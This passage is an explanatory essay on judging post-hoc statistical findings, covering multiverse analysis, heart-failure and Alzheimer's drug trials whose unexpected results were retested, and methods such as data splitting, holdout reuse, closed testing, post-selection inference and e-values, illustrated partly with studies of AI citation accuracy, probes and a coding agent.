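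5. Test the results jointly. The specifications share the same data, so researchers can't count them as separate votes. One solution is to shuffle the data so that no effect remains, rerun all the specifications, and repeat this many times to see how often chance gives a set of results as extreme as the real one.

A multiverse analysis can be persuasive when nearly all its specifications agree. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe an earlier study of whether birth order affects narrow personality traits such as risk-taking. For almost every trait, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference. The specification curve also showed which specifications a researcher could have picked to claim a difference.

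Readers can also use the method without a record of what the authors tried. If a probe passes in one specification but fails in all the similar ones, they can see that the pass is fragile.

### When weak specifications distort the picture

Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated data in which inflammation affected depression. The 1,216 estimates from these data ran from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01, and only 27% were significant. A reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that inflammation had no effect.

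They had deliberately included bad specifications along with good ones. Some used a single noisy blood marker, which weakens any association. Half adjusted for fatigue, which in this simulation was caused by both inflammation and depression. Among equally fatigued people, those who are not depressed are more likely to have another cause of fatigue, such as inflammation, so adjusting for fatigue creates a misleading negative link between inflammation and depression.

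A few poor options can affect most specifications. If a study involves five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time, only one of the 32 specifications uses the better option throughout, so the median mostly reflects specifications with at least one worse choice.

Weak specifications can also make a result look better than it is. If a team doesn't adjust for something that causes both inflammation and depression, the estimate may be too high in every specification that omits it. A joint test can't rule out this error because it can only show that the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, and bias produces patterns too. Rohrer and colleagues also warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most common result is the most likely to be true.

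The choice of specifications can strongly affect what an analysis finds, as a dispute about teenagers' use of digital technology shows. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification-curve analysis on three data sets and concluded that any association between digital technology use and well-being was small. Del Giudice and Gangestad object that the analysis included more than 15,000 shortened versions of well-being questionnaires. They estimate that a single item from one of these questionnaires has a reliability of about 0.14, compared with about 0.80 for the full version, where 1 would mean no measurement error. Twenge and colleagues ran their own specification-curve analysis on the same data sets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

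Del Giudice and Gangestad propose sorting each analytic decision into one of three kinds before running any analyses. If the options measure the same effect equally well and with similar precision, they belong in one multiverse. If one option is better, researchers should drop the others or analyse them separately. If nobody knows which is better, each option should get its own multiverse, treated as exploratory. In the simulated study, this sorting replaces the 1,216 specifications with two sets of six.

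Researchers can do some of this sorting after seeing the data. One of the four blood markers barely correlated with the other three, which suggested it was a poor measure of inflammation. That evidence came from the markers' relations with variables other than depression, so using it could not systematically inflate the main result.

Authors might classify decisions in whichever way helps them. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that authors must justify each classification with evidence or theory, so readers can challenge it. Rohrer and colleagues find the distinctions sensible but doubt that they will settle many arguments. The sorting depends on researchers' knowledge of their subject and of statistics, and uncertain cases will be common. Even honest researchers may end up with different multiverses, and without preregistration, researchers could call options equivalent when that suits their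 result.

Rohrer and colleagues think multiverse analysis works better for criticising a study than for reaching an answer. A critic who wants to show how many results the authors could have reported may reasonably include analyses with different estimands, because the authors might have tried those too. Someone who wants to know whether inflammation causes depression can't combine them this way, because analyses with different estimands answer different questions. In a post-hoc multiverse, sorting the analyses by estimand is most credible if the researchers do it before they see the estimates, or give the job to someone who hasn't seen them.

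### A trigger that did not fire

The citation study contains a borderline case that tests the five questions together. Naboulsi's main analysis excluded answers whose only citations were unverifiable, which could bias the comparison between training stages if some stages lost more answers than others. A registered sensitivity analysis counted unverifiable citations as fabricated, so that no answer had to be left out. Under the plan, this analysis would have equal status with the main one if the share of excluded answers about obscure works rose or fell steadily across the four stages.

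The shares were 2.25%, 2.85%, 2.58% and 2.21%, so the trigger condition was not met. Naboulsi promoted the analysis anyway, recorded the decision before the confirmatory fit, and reported both facts. The stated reason was that the share for legal questions fell at every stage, from 7.84% to 5.55%, a pattern not visible in the overall figures.

The promoted analysis keeps the estimand and changes an assumption about missing information, so it is a true sensitivity analysis. The reason for promoting it concerned exclusions, not the predicted effect. Although the promotion came before the confirmatory fit, Naboulsi had already seen some outcomes, because he had fitted the model for the second prediction to part of the data to test whether the judge's standards had drifted. Readers have to trust that this early work did not influence the promotion.

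The legal pattern is also weaker evidence of a problem than it looks. Four unrelated numbers fall in ascending or descending order one time in 12. The study covered three subject areas, so the chance of seeing such an order in at least one is about 23%. On the other hand, the author, Naboulsi, had expected to take the more drastic step of removing the legal questions from the main analysis, but kept them because removing them would have deleted one of the registered tests.

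The promotion did not change the conclusions. The estimate for the failed prediction moved from 0.084 to 0.085, and the estimate for the successful one rose from 4.62 to 4.77. This is only mildly reassuring, because the exclusions had removed just 355 of 43,200 answers.

Naboulsi defends the decision to promote the sensitivity analysis by arguing that an unnecessary one only adds a paragraph, while a necessary one that was omitted can't be restored once the results are known. That is a good argument for running and reporting the analysis, but the plan already provided for that. Promotion matters only if the two analyses disagree. If the claim had needed support from both, promotion would have made the test stricter. If support from either had been enough, the promoted analysis could have rescued a claim that the original analysis didn't support.

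## What happened when post-hoc findings in medicine were tested again

Drug companies and public funders sometimes run a second trial to test an unexpected finding from the first, with the relevant outcome set in advance as the primary endpoint. These trials show how well post-hoc findings hold up in new patients, which re-analyzing old data cannot show. Several of the best-documented cases come from heart failure, where deaths are common enough for a trial of a few thousand people to compare survival.

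Some of these findings were not strictly post hoc, because the investigators had planned to analyze the subgroup or outcome. But they had not planned to use it to judge whether the drug worked, and it became the main finding only after the trial missed its primary endpoint.

### Amlodipine in non-ischaemic heart failure

Earlier studies had found that calcium-channel blockers increased illness and deaths in people with heart failure. The PRAISE trial compared one of these drugs, amlodipine, with placebo in 1,153 patients with severe heart failure. The primary endpoint, death from any cause or hospital admission for a major cardiovascular event, occurred in 42% of the placebo group and 39% of the amlodipine group (p = 0.31), so the trial failed.

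The investigators had also divided patients by whether coronary artery disease had caused their heart failure. Amlodipine made no difference to those with coronary disease. In the others, who had non-ischaemic heart failure, it cut deaths by 46% (p < 0.001). This was a very good subgroup finding by the usual standards. Packer, Schiattarella and colleagues (2026), in *Does Characterization of Phenotypic Heterogeneity Provide Mechanistic Insights*, point out that this was the main prespecified subgroup, and that the investigators had used the same division to balance the treatment groups at randomisation. The difference in amlodipine's effect between the two kinds of patient was also significant (p = 0.004).

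The investigators also had an explanation for the finding. According to slides on the FDA website, they thought these patients were prone to spasms in the heart's small blood vessels, which amlodipine would block. The slides also include the comment that "Physicians can always think of a mechanism". Scans and blood tests from the same trial could not confirm the explanation, because if luck had put healthier patients in the amlodipine group, they would have had better test results as well as fewer deaths.

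The second trial, PRAISE-2, enrolled 1,654 patients with non-ischaemic heart failure and followed them for a median of 33 months. *Effect of amlodipine on the survival of patients* (2013) reports 278 deaths with amlodipine and 262 with placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates in the two groups, was 1.09, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval was 0.92 to 1.29, which rules out anything close to the original 46% reduction. According to Packer and colleagues, the protocol, dose and investigators were the same as before, which leaves little except chance to explain the different results.

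Pooling the non-ischaemic patients from both trials gives a hazard ratio of 0.97. The first trial's result has little influence on this figure because it came from only 119 deaths, compared with 540 in PRAISE-2.

If amlodipine did nothing, the chance of a p-value below 0.001 in either of two subgroups would be about 1 in 500. But cardiologists have run hundreds of trials, many with more than two subgroups, so chance could well have produced a result like this in one of them, and it would have attracted attention whichever trial it came from. According to *CHF drug trials are highlight of ACC 2000*, Packer told a conference in 2000 that the original benefit was most likely due to chance. The full results of PRAISE-2 appeared in a journal 13 years later, a delay that NEJM's *Faint PRAISE* (2013) describes.

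### Losartan against captopril

In older people with heart failure, ELITE compared captopril, an established treatment, with losartan, a newer drug that acts on the same hormone system. The primary endpoint was a lasting rise in blood creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble. According to Primary Care Notebook, it occurred in 10.5% of patients in each group.

Unexpectedly, fewer patients died on losartan (4.8%) than on captopril (8.7%), a reduction of 46% (p = 0.035). The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluation of Losartan in the Elderly* (2010) lists death from any cause as one of three secondary endpoints, so the investigators had planned to count deaths, but not as the trial's main outcome. The evidence was also weak, because the confidence interval for the reduction ran from 5% to 69%. An interval that wide implies only about 50 deaths in the whole trial.

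*Effect of losartan compared with captopril on mortality* (Pitt, Poole-Wilson and colleagues, 2000) reports the second trial, ELITE II, which enrolled 3,152 patients and had death from any cause as its primary endpoint. The death rate was 11.7% a year with losartan and 10.4% with captopril, a hazard ratio of 1.13 (p = 0.16). The lower end of the confidence interval was 0.95, so at best losartan reduced deaths by about 5%. Pitt and colleagues concluded that doctors should still start with captopril's class of drugs.

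ELITE also found that patients tolerated losartan better than captopril, and this finding held in ELITE II. In the first trial, 12.2% of patients could not tolerate losartan, compared with 20.8% for captopril (p = 0.002). In ELITE II, 9.7% of patients stopped losartan because of side effects and 14.7% stopped captopril (p < 0.001). The gap was smaller but still large enough to matter to patients. Neither tolerability nor deaths was ELITE's primary endpoint, but the tolerability finding had the smaller p-value. The trial also had more data on it, because tolerability problems are much more common than deaths.

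### Carvedilol

Carvedilol is a beta-blocker, a type of drug that slows the heart. Its developers ran four American trials of it in heart failure. The primary endpoint in three of them was how much exercise patients could manage, and carvedilol failed on it each time. But among the roughly 1,100 patients in the four trials, 31 on placebo died (7.8%), compared with 22 on carvedilol (3.2%), a 65% reduction in the risk of death (confidence interval 39% to 80%).

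Sensible Medicine's *Can Data Just Speak for Itself?* recounts that total mortality was neither a primary nor a secondary endpoint. The mortality finding therefore had less basis in the trial's plan than amlodipine's subgroup or losartan's secondary endpoint. The first FDA advisory committee to consider it voted against the drug.

Lemuel Moyé defended the committee's reasoning by arguing that a trial has a limited allowance of false positives. Once the primary endpoint had missed the 0.05 threshold, the investigators had used up that allowance and could not claim a significant result on anything else. This is a sound rule for keeping a trial's overall false-positive rate at 5%. Sensible Medicine's account concludes from it that the mortality result was very likely false, but that doesn't follow. A useless drug would be unlikely to produce a p-value below 0.001 even if the investigators, like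 the probe team, had 20 independent results to choose from.

A reader of the article objected to Moyé's argument with an analogy. If police drop one suspect and arrest another, the earlier suspect doesn't weaken the fingerprint evidence against the second. The analogy works well here because anyone would check deaths in a heart-failure trial. It would work less well for an obscure outcome chosen from a long list, for the same reason that a match from a large DNA database can be weak evidence.

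A second FDA committee backed carvedilol on 27 February 1997. By then, a separate trial had tested the drug in 415 patients in Australia and New Zealand. *More News on Carvedilol* reports that the drug again failed to improve exercise but reduced a combined measure of deaths and heart-failure admissions by 26%.

COPERNICUS then used death from any cause as the primary endpoint and enrolled 2,289 people with severe heart failure. According to Relias Media's *Beta Blockers for Congestive Heart Failure*, 18.5% of the placebo group had died after one year, compared with 11.4% of the carvedilol group. The risk of death was 35% lower with carvedilol (p = 0.0014).

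Carvedilol did reduce mortality in COPERNICUS, but only by about half as much as the first trials had suggested. Some shrinkage is expected when people notice an estimate because it is large. The COPERNICUS patients were also much sicker, so the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing. The prespecified primary result, that carvedilol did not help patients exercise more, was never overturned. The mortality finding was a supplementary analysis because it answered a different question, though it turned out to matter more than the primary result.

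### Why carvedilol held up and amlodipine didn't

Both drugs had p-values below 0.001, so the p-values could not help choose between them. Prespecification would have favoured amlodipine, but two other considerations favoured carvedilol. First, carvedilol's result covered everyone in the programme, whereas amlodipine's could be true only if a drug saved many lives in one kind of heart failure and none in another. Second, earlier trials of similar drugs favoured carvedilol. An early trial of another beta-blocker, bisoprolol, had found 20% fewer deaths, though with only 621 patients it was too small to give a clear answer (p = 0.22). Earlier drugs in amlodipine's class, the calcium-channel blockers, had done harm.

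Outside evidence can make a large difference to how convincing a finding is. Suppose a finding is 30 times as probable if the drug works as if it doesn't. A reader who started with a 0.20 probability that the drug works would end at 0.88, but one who started at 0.01 would end at 0.23. Later trials strengthened the case for beta-blockers as a class. A second bisoprolol trial, with 2,647 patients, found 34% fewer deaths, and *Milestones in Heart Failure* reports that metoprolol also improved survival.

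Carvedilol benefited from the same reasoning again after CAPRICORN, a trial of 1,959 people who had recently had heart attacks. The original primary endpoint was death from any cause, but the investigators changed it partway through to a combination of death and hospital admission. Carvedilol had no significant effect on the new endpoint (p = 0.30), but deaths alone were 23% lower with the drug (p = 0.03). Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *GSK Coreg adds mortality claim* notes that the result for deaths did not meet the prespecified threshold of 0.004. The FDA still approved carvedilol for use after heart attacks, after its advisers had considered the other trials of carvedilol and of beta-blockers generally.

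A primary endpoint can also fail because it was a poor measure. The organisers of CHAMPION PLATFORM, a trial of the anti-clotting drug cangrelor, stopped it early because the drug showed no benefit. The trial's definition of a heart attack could not reliably identify attacks that happened soon after a procedure to open a blocked artery. In the next trial, CHAMPION PHOENIX, the investigators judged heart attacks more carefully and found 22% fewer events with cangrelor (p = 0.005). If they had only rescored the first trial, readers could reasonably have suspected them of choosing a definition because it favoured the drug.

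Faults in how a trial was run can be just as important, but they are harder to judge. TOPCAT tested spironolactone in patients whose hearts still pumped normally, and the result was not significant (hazard ratio 0.89, p = 0.14). Patients in Russia and Georgia had very few of the expected deaths and hospital admissions, which suggested that many of them did not have the disease or that the trial had gone wrong there. Without those two countries, the hazard ratio was 0.82 (p = 0.026). The analysts excluded them because of the low event rate, not the size of the drug's effect, but they made that choice after seeing the outcomes. Packer and colleagues say that large trials have since established a benefit from spironolactone's class of drugs in such patients. That makes the exclusion look more reasonable, although a new trial of spironolactone itself would be more direct evidence.

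### Aducanumab, where the regulator could not wait

The FDA had to decide whether to approve aducanumab, an antibody against the amyloid plaques of Alzheimer's disease, before anyone had run another trial. Biogen had tested the drug in two almost identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with 3,285 patients in total. Patients received a high dose, a low dose or placebo. The primary endpoint was the change in a dementia score that runs from 0 to 18, where higher is worse.

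In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials after a planned interim analysis predicted failure. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* explains that this analysis had pooled the two trials. Six months later, with more data, Biogen announced that EMERGE had succeeded at the high dose. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that scores worsened by 1.74 points on placebo and 1.35 on the high dose, a difference of 22%. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo. The low dose showed no benefit in either trial, according to *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?*.

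*FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer’s Disease* criticises Biogen for relying on post-hoc analyses. The criticism is only partly fair, because the EMERGE result was on the endpoint fixed in advance. But Biogen did have to justify, after the fact, giving EMERGE more weight than ENGAGE. Weighted equally, the two trials show an average benefit of less than 0.2 points.

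Biogen's justification was the dose. It had changed the protocol during the trials so that more patients could reach the highest dose, but the change came too late for more of the patients in ENGAGE, which had started earlier. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer’s disease* gives the share who reached full dosing as 29% in EMERGE and 22% in ENGAGE. This could plausibly explain some difference between the trials, but not one this large. If the benefit had been proportional to the share of patients on the full dose, ENGAGE should have shown about three-quarters of the EMERGE benefit, or roughly 0.30 points, but it showed none. Chance could account for the rest of the difference, but it could equally have produced the success in EMERGE.

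FDA staff disagreed about the EMERGE trial. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* quotes the agency's clinical review, which called the effect "robust" and noted that the secondary endpoints agreed with the primary one. The statistical review raised concerns about the design and data quality, and expressed doubt that EMERGE still counted as an adequate, well-controlled trial. Agreement between endpoints also provides less support than it seems to, because they measure related things in the same patients. A group that does better by chance on one dementia scale will probably do better on the others too.

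In November 2020, ten of an advisory committee's 11 members voted against aducanumab and one abstained. The FDA approved it in June 2021 through its accelerated programme, which can accept an effect on a biological marker, in this case amyloid plaques, before a drug has clearly been shown to help patients. *Conventional Versus New Treatment* reports that three committee members resigned in protest, and that regulators in Europe and Japan declined to approve the drug. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would give up aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial. The dosing explanation was therefore never tested the way amlodipine was in PRAISE-2.

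Supporters of approving aducanumab could argue, as with carvedilol, that patients had few options and could not wait years for another trial. Approving carvedilol turned out well, but its committee had a new trial whose results agreed with the earlier finding. For aducanumab, the committee had conflicting results from two trials run at the same time.

### How seldom subgroup claims hold

The ISIS-2 trial, which included more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, showed that aspirin saves lives. It also produced the best-known warning about subgroups, when the investigators divided the patients by star sign to show how misleading such analyses can be. Aspirin appeared to slightly harm patients born under Gemini or Libra, with 9% more deaths, while it reduced deaths by 28% among everyone else.

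Statisticians usually recommend an interaction test to check whether the effect differs between subgroups. Researchers often skip it and note only that the effect is significant in one subgroup but not in another, which can easily happen when the true effect is the same in both. *Subgroup Analysis in Pulmonary Hypertension-Specific Therapy Clinical Trials* found 11 trials that claimed a subgroup difference, of which only three reported an interaction test. The difference between patients born under Gemini or Libra and those born under the other ten star signs would have passed even this test, with a p-value below 0.01, because the investigators could pick the pair after seeing the deaths, and there are 66 ways to choose two signs from 12.

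In *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues (2017) examined whether later research supported subgroup claims. They found 117 claims in the abstracts of 64 trials, only 46 of which were backed by a significant interaction test. Researchers had later tried to corroborate five of those 46, and none of the five attempts found a significant subgroup effect.

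All five claims failed when retested, but five is a very small sample. If 45% of such claims were true and every retest gave the right answer, five failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. Retests can also miss real differences. With two subgroups of equal size, a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect a difference in treatment effect between them as to detect an overall effect of the same size.

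Packer and colleagues add several cases from trials in patients with heart failure whose hearts still pump normally. The drug perindopril failed overall in one trial but seemed to help patients who had previously had a heart attack. Praliciguat failed overall in another but seemed to help women and younger patients. Later trials supported neither finding. However, the later trials cited for praliciguat tested a related drug, vericiguat, so they are less direct than PRAISE-2, which retested the original trial's drug at the same dose.

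### The findings nobody tested again

We can't estimate from these cases what share of all post-hoc findings are true, because sponsors retest only the few that look most promising. Of 435 cardiovascular trials, 174 missed their primary endpoint, and 93 of those had at least one positive secondary finding. Running a new trial for each would cost far too much.

This selection could make post-hoc findings look either less or more reliable than they are, and nobody knows which bias is stronger. Sponsors tend to retest findings with large effects, and the largest estimates are the most likely to be exaggerated. That would make the retested findings less reliable than the rest. But sponsors also prefer findings that experts consider plausible and that concern important outcomes such as death, and these may be more likely than average to be true.

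Writers also select which retests to describe. Teachers of statistics often pair amlodipine with vesnarinone, another heart-failure drug whose early survival benefit disappeared in a larger trial. A commenter on another Sensible Medicine article objected that these pairs look cherry-picked to cause alarm, and that the first results had shown only that another trial was worth running. Carvedilol, an example on the other side, is just as selectively chosen.

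Some findings also change medical practice without a second trial. ASCOT compared blood-pressure treatments based on amlodipine and atenolol. The trial missed its primary endpoint (p = 0.11), but patients on the amlodipine-based treatment had far fewer strokes. Stroke was a secondary endpoint, and an obvious one for a blood-pressure trial. The result helped turn doctors against atenolol as an early choice of treatment. If doctors accept the most convincing findings like this without a retest, those findings are never counted as successes, and the share that held up will look lower than it should.

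## Statistical methods that allow a choice after the data

A new trial is too expensive for most promising findings, and the invented probe team may have no more transcripts to collect. Some statistical methods let researchers choose an analysis after seeing data and still keep a stated error rate. All of them require researchers to fix something in advance, such as which data to set aside or which hypotheses are candidates, and the error rate holds only for choices made within those limits.

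### Splitting the data

The simplest method is to divide the data at random, explore one part freely, write down a single test, and run it once on the other part. The second part had no influence on the choice of test, so the test keeps its 5% false-positive rate however many variants the team tried on the first part.

Splitting the transcripts reduces power. With all of them, the probe team's frozen test had a power of 0.80 against a true AUROC of 0.575. With half, the standard error rises from 0.03 to 0.042 and the power falls to 0.55. The team must also pick the right variant in the first half. If one of 20 independent variants has a true AUROC of 0.575 and the rest are useless, it scores best in the first half about 48% of the time, so the whole procedure confirms it only about 26% of the time.

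If a team can list its 20 variants in advance, testing them all on the full data with a Bonferroni correction (a threshold of 0.05 divided by 20) is better than splitting the data. The working variant then passes about 38% of the time. Splitting is more useful when researchers can't say beforehand what they might want to try.

A data split fails if the two parts are not independent, for example because answers from one conversation ended up in both. It also can't detect faults that both parts share, such as wrong labels.

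Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, split a study of a coding agent by computing service rather than at random. The agent was built on Gemma 4, a Google language model. When the agent's conversation grows too long, the surrounding software shortens it, and the agent loses what it had found. Renor tested whether the agent would solve more tasks if the software restated the agent's last finding.

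On 16 tasks run on one service, the model's raw reasoning leaked into its output in six runs with the reminder and in none without it (p = 0.009). Renor wrote this up as a hypothesis in code before reading any results with the reminder from a second service, then tested it on 32 tasks there. There were five leaks with the reminder and five without. A second hypothesis from the first service also failed.

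The original p-value came from one of 23 post-hoc tests. If there were no real effects, 23 independent tests would produce at least one p-value that small about 18% of the time. But the services differed in their software and mix of tasks, so a real effect confined to the first service would also have failed the second test. Splitting the data at random would have avoided this ambiguity.

### Reusing a holdout set

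Machine-learning researchers routinely keep back a holdout set to check their models, but they often use it more than once. This can make a useless classifier look accurate, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set because the analyst had used that set to choose the measurements.

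Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The algorithm compares its average on the training set with its average on the holdout set.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 with some random noise added, the algorithm returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
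4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Thresholdout guarantees that, with a probability set in advance, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a stated distance of the truth, even if each question depends on the previous answers. An analyst can use a large holdout set to answer an enormous number of questions this way, provided few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy estimate of 63%. The analyst could still find a good classifier when 20 of the measurements really were related to the label.

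The proven guarantee needs far more data than most studies have. For 20 questions, a maximum error of 0.05, a 95% guarantee and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 4.5 million holdout examples. A standard bound for 20 questions fixed in advance requires about 1,300. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment and did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use. For a team with a few hundred transcripts, the practical lesson is to limit and count the times anyone looks at the holdout set.

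### Choosing from a list fixed in advance

Closed testing suits researchers who can list their hypotheses in advance but want to choose among them after seeing the data. In the version that Goeman and Solari (2011) proposed in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, researchers pick any set of results, and the method gives a minimum number of real effects in that set, with 95% confidence. A conventional correction for multiple tests instead takes an error rate and returns the results that researchers may claim.

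Suppose the probe team's three endpoints are whether the probe beats chance on separate sets of sales, medical and legal transcripts, and the p-values are 0.01, 0.06 and 0.08. The team tests each hypothesis of no effect and also every combination of them. For the combinations, it can use Fisher's method, which multiplies independent p-values together and calculates how often chance would produce a product that small.

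| Hypothesis: the probe does no better than chance on | P-value | Rejected at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| sales transcripts | 0.01 | yes |
| medical transcripts | 0.06 | no |
| legal transcripts | 0.08 | no |
| sales and medical | 0.005 | yes |
| sales and legal | 0.007 | yes |
| medical and legal | 0.03 | yes |
| all three | 0.003 | yes |

Closed testing rejects a hypothesis only if its own test and the tests of all larger combinations containing it are significant. All five rejections stand in this case. To find the minimum number of real effects in a chosen set, the team takes the number of hypotheses in the set and subtracts the number in its largest unrejected combination.

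If the team picks all three endpoints, at least two of the effects are real, because the largest unrejected combinations have only one member (medical alone or legal alone). If it picks only medical and legal, at least one effect is real, although the team can't say which. If it picks medical alone, the minimum number of real effects is zero.

All these bounds depend on a single test. The probe is useless on some of the three sets, or perhaps on none. The procedure tests the combination of exactly those sets, and that test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time. If that test doesn't reject, the procedure can't reject any true hypothesis, because every true hypothesis is part of that combination. So the bounds are all correct together at least 95% of the time, and the team can study every one before choosing.

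The method can find evidence that individual tests miss. Goeman and Solari give an example with p-values of 0.051, 0.064, 0.097 and 0.108. None is significant alone, but if the tests are independent, at least two of the first three effects are real.

Closed testing can also expose false confidence. In another of their examples, a standard program selected four of ten body measurements as predictors of weight in 22 men. The p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.036 but did not account for this selection. Closed testing supported only the claim that at least one of the four was relevant. If the researchers had named those four in advance, they could have claimed that at least two were relevant.

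The result also depends on which test researchers use for each combination. Fisher's method assumes independent tests, so it would not be valid if the probe team's three sets shared transcripts. Bonferroni's correction allows for any dependence, but it would leave the team with only the sales result. Goeman and Solari apply Fisher's method to 16 possible side effects of a drug and conclude that at least one of three stomach and mouth complaints is real. They concede that the independence of the 16 tests is debatable. Side effects often occur together in the same patients, so their conclusion about the three complaints is shaky.

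The number of combinations is also a problem, because a list of n hypotheses has 2^n − 1 of them, which is 1,023 for ten hypotheses and over a million for 20. Shortcuts exist for some tests, including Fisher's, but *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) notes that power declines quickly once the hypotheses number in the hundreds. More fundamentally, the bounds cover only hypotheses on the list, so if the team later thinks of a new way to exclude transcripts, the guarantee does not apply to the resulting test.

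### Allowing for the selection of a model

*Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) deals with the common practice of choosing a regression's predictors after seeing the data. This choice affects what the coefficients mean as well as their values. Younger people might buy an expensive gadget less often than older people do, but more often than older people with the same income. The coefficient for age reflects the first comparison if the model omits income and the second if it includes income. With ten candidate predictors, the possible models contain 5,120 different coefficients in total.

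The method widens every confidence interval by the same multiplier, chosen so that the intervals for all these coefficients are correct together 95% of the time. Researchers can then pick a model with an algorithm, by looking at plots or on a hunch, and the intervals for that model are still valid. They don't have to describe how they chose, so this is one of the few guarantees that cover undocumented judgment.

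The intervals can become very wide. The multiplier depends on how the predictors correlate, and in unfavourable cases it grows with the square root of the number of predictors. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) gives an upper rate of 0.866 times that square root. With 100 predictors, this is about 8.7 standard errors on each side of the estimate, compared with the usual 1.96. Researchers can narrow the intervals by deciding beforehand to consider only models with a few predictors.

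The method assumes a list of predictors fixed in advance, normally distributed errors with equal variance, and a sound independent estimate of that variance. According to *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020), statisticians had developed it only for continuous outcomes. It would cover a late decision to adjust Drug X's effect on blood pressure for age, but not switching to a different outcome or removing some patients.

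Another approach is to adjust only for the selection that took place, by measuring how surprising a result is given that the selection rule picked it. Fithian, Sun and Taylor developed a general theory of this approach, and *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (2014) applies it to procedures that select predictors one after another.

Suppose the best of 20 independent probe variants has an AUROC of 0.57 with a standard error of 0.03, which gives an ordinary p-value of 0.01. The team is looking at this variant only because it beat the runner-up, so its score should be compared only with scores that would also have beaten the runner-up. If the runner-up scored 0.53, a useless variant that beat it would reach 0.57 about 6% of the time, so the corrected p-value is 0.06. If the runner-up scored 0.565, the corrected p-value is 0.65, because most useless variants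 that beat it would also reach 0.57.

Bonferroni's correction gives 0.20 in both cases. Conditioning on the selection does better than Bonferroni when the top result is far ahead of the others, and worse when it is close to them. It also requires an exact selection rule, such as "the highest AUROC of these 20". A team cannot condition on "the one that seemed most convincing when we looked at the plots".

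### E-values and late significance levels

Under the standard theory, a team can't choose to report significance at the 0.001 level because it obtained a p-value of 0.001. It would have used the 0.05 level if the p-value had been 0.04, and a level chosen after seeing the data doesn't control the error rate.

Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, illustrates the danger with decisions about a vaccine. Suppose that if the vaccine doesn't work well enough, giving it to everyone over 60 costs 20 units, giving it to everyone over 40 costs 100, and giving it to the whole population costs 500. Officials want the average loss from acting on an inadequate vaccine to be at most 1 unit. They might therefore demand a p-value of 0.05 for the first action, 0.01 for the second and 0.002 for the third, and take the most drastic action the result allows. The average loss is then

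(0.05 − 0.01) × 20 + (0.01 − 0.002) × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6

which is well over the limit. With more possible actions, the average loss can grow without bound.

The solution is to replace the p-value with an e-value, which is the observed value of a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no effect. Large e-values are evidence of an effect. When there is no effect, the statistic has at most a 1-in-20 chance of reaching 20, so a team that claims an effect only when the e-value is at least 20 has a false-positive rate of at most 5%. For two exact hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is an e-value, which is why it has the 1-in-20 limit that Savage relied on.

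If the officials use an e-value, they can take an action when its possible loss is no more than the e-value times their limit. The actions then require e-values of 20, 100 and 500. Because the e-value averages at most 1, this rule keeps the average loss within the limit. It does so even if the officials think of new actions after seeing the data, or if nobody knows what they would have considered had the data been different. The guarantee is about average loss, so a level of 0.001 chosen afterwards doesn't have its usual meaning of a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

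The method lets researchers choose the significance level after seeing the data, but not the endpoint, because Grünwald's guarantee holds only if they chose the statistic behind the e-value beforehand. Suppose the probe team gives each of its 20 variants an e-value of 20 if the variant passes at 0.05 and zero otherwise. A useless variant's e-value then averages 1, the maximum allowed. But among 20 independent useless variants, at least one passes 64% of the time, so the largest of the 20 values averages about 12.8 and is not a valid e-value. The team could validly use the average of all 20, but if one variant passes and 19 fail, that average is 1, which is no evidence of an effect.

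E-values can also require stronger results than p-values do. The probe score of 0.57 has a p-value of 0.01, but the likelihood ratio for a true AUROC of 0.575 against 0.5 is only 15, below the 20 needed to reject at the 5% level. Researchers can avoid this stronger requirement by using the all-or-nothing e-value, which rejects exactly when the ordinary test does, but it never exceeds 20, so it can't support a stricter level. Statisticians began to develop e-values systematically only in 2019, and Grünwald warns that many common problems still lack a good one.

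### Adding data after the first result

E-values also let researchers look at one study, decide whether to run another, and multiply the two e-values. With p-values, they must keep the new study's test separate, as Renor did in the coding agent study.

On the first 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without it, a gain of 8.3 percentage points (p = 0.22). Renor then decided to add 50 tasks and registered the extension, with its own primary test, before collecting any of its data. Renor did not pool the new tasks with the first 48 to repeat the original test. On the new tasks, the agent solved 18 with the reminder and 23 without it, a loss of 10 percentage points (p = 0.125). Over all 98 tasks, it solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without it. Renor treated this combined result as secondary and made no confirmatory claim from it.

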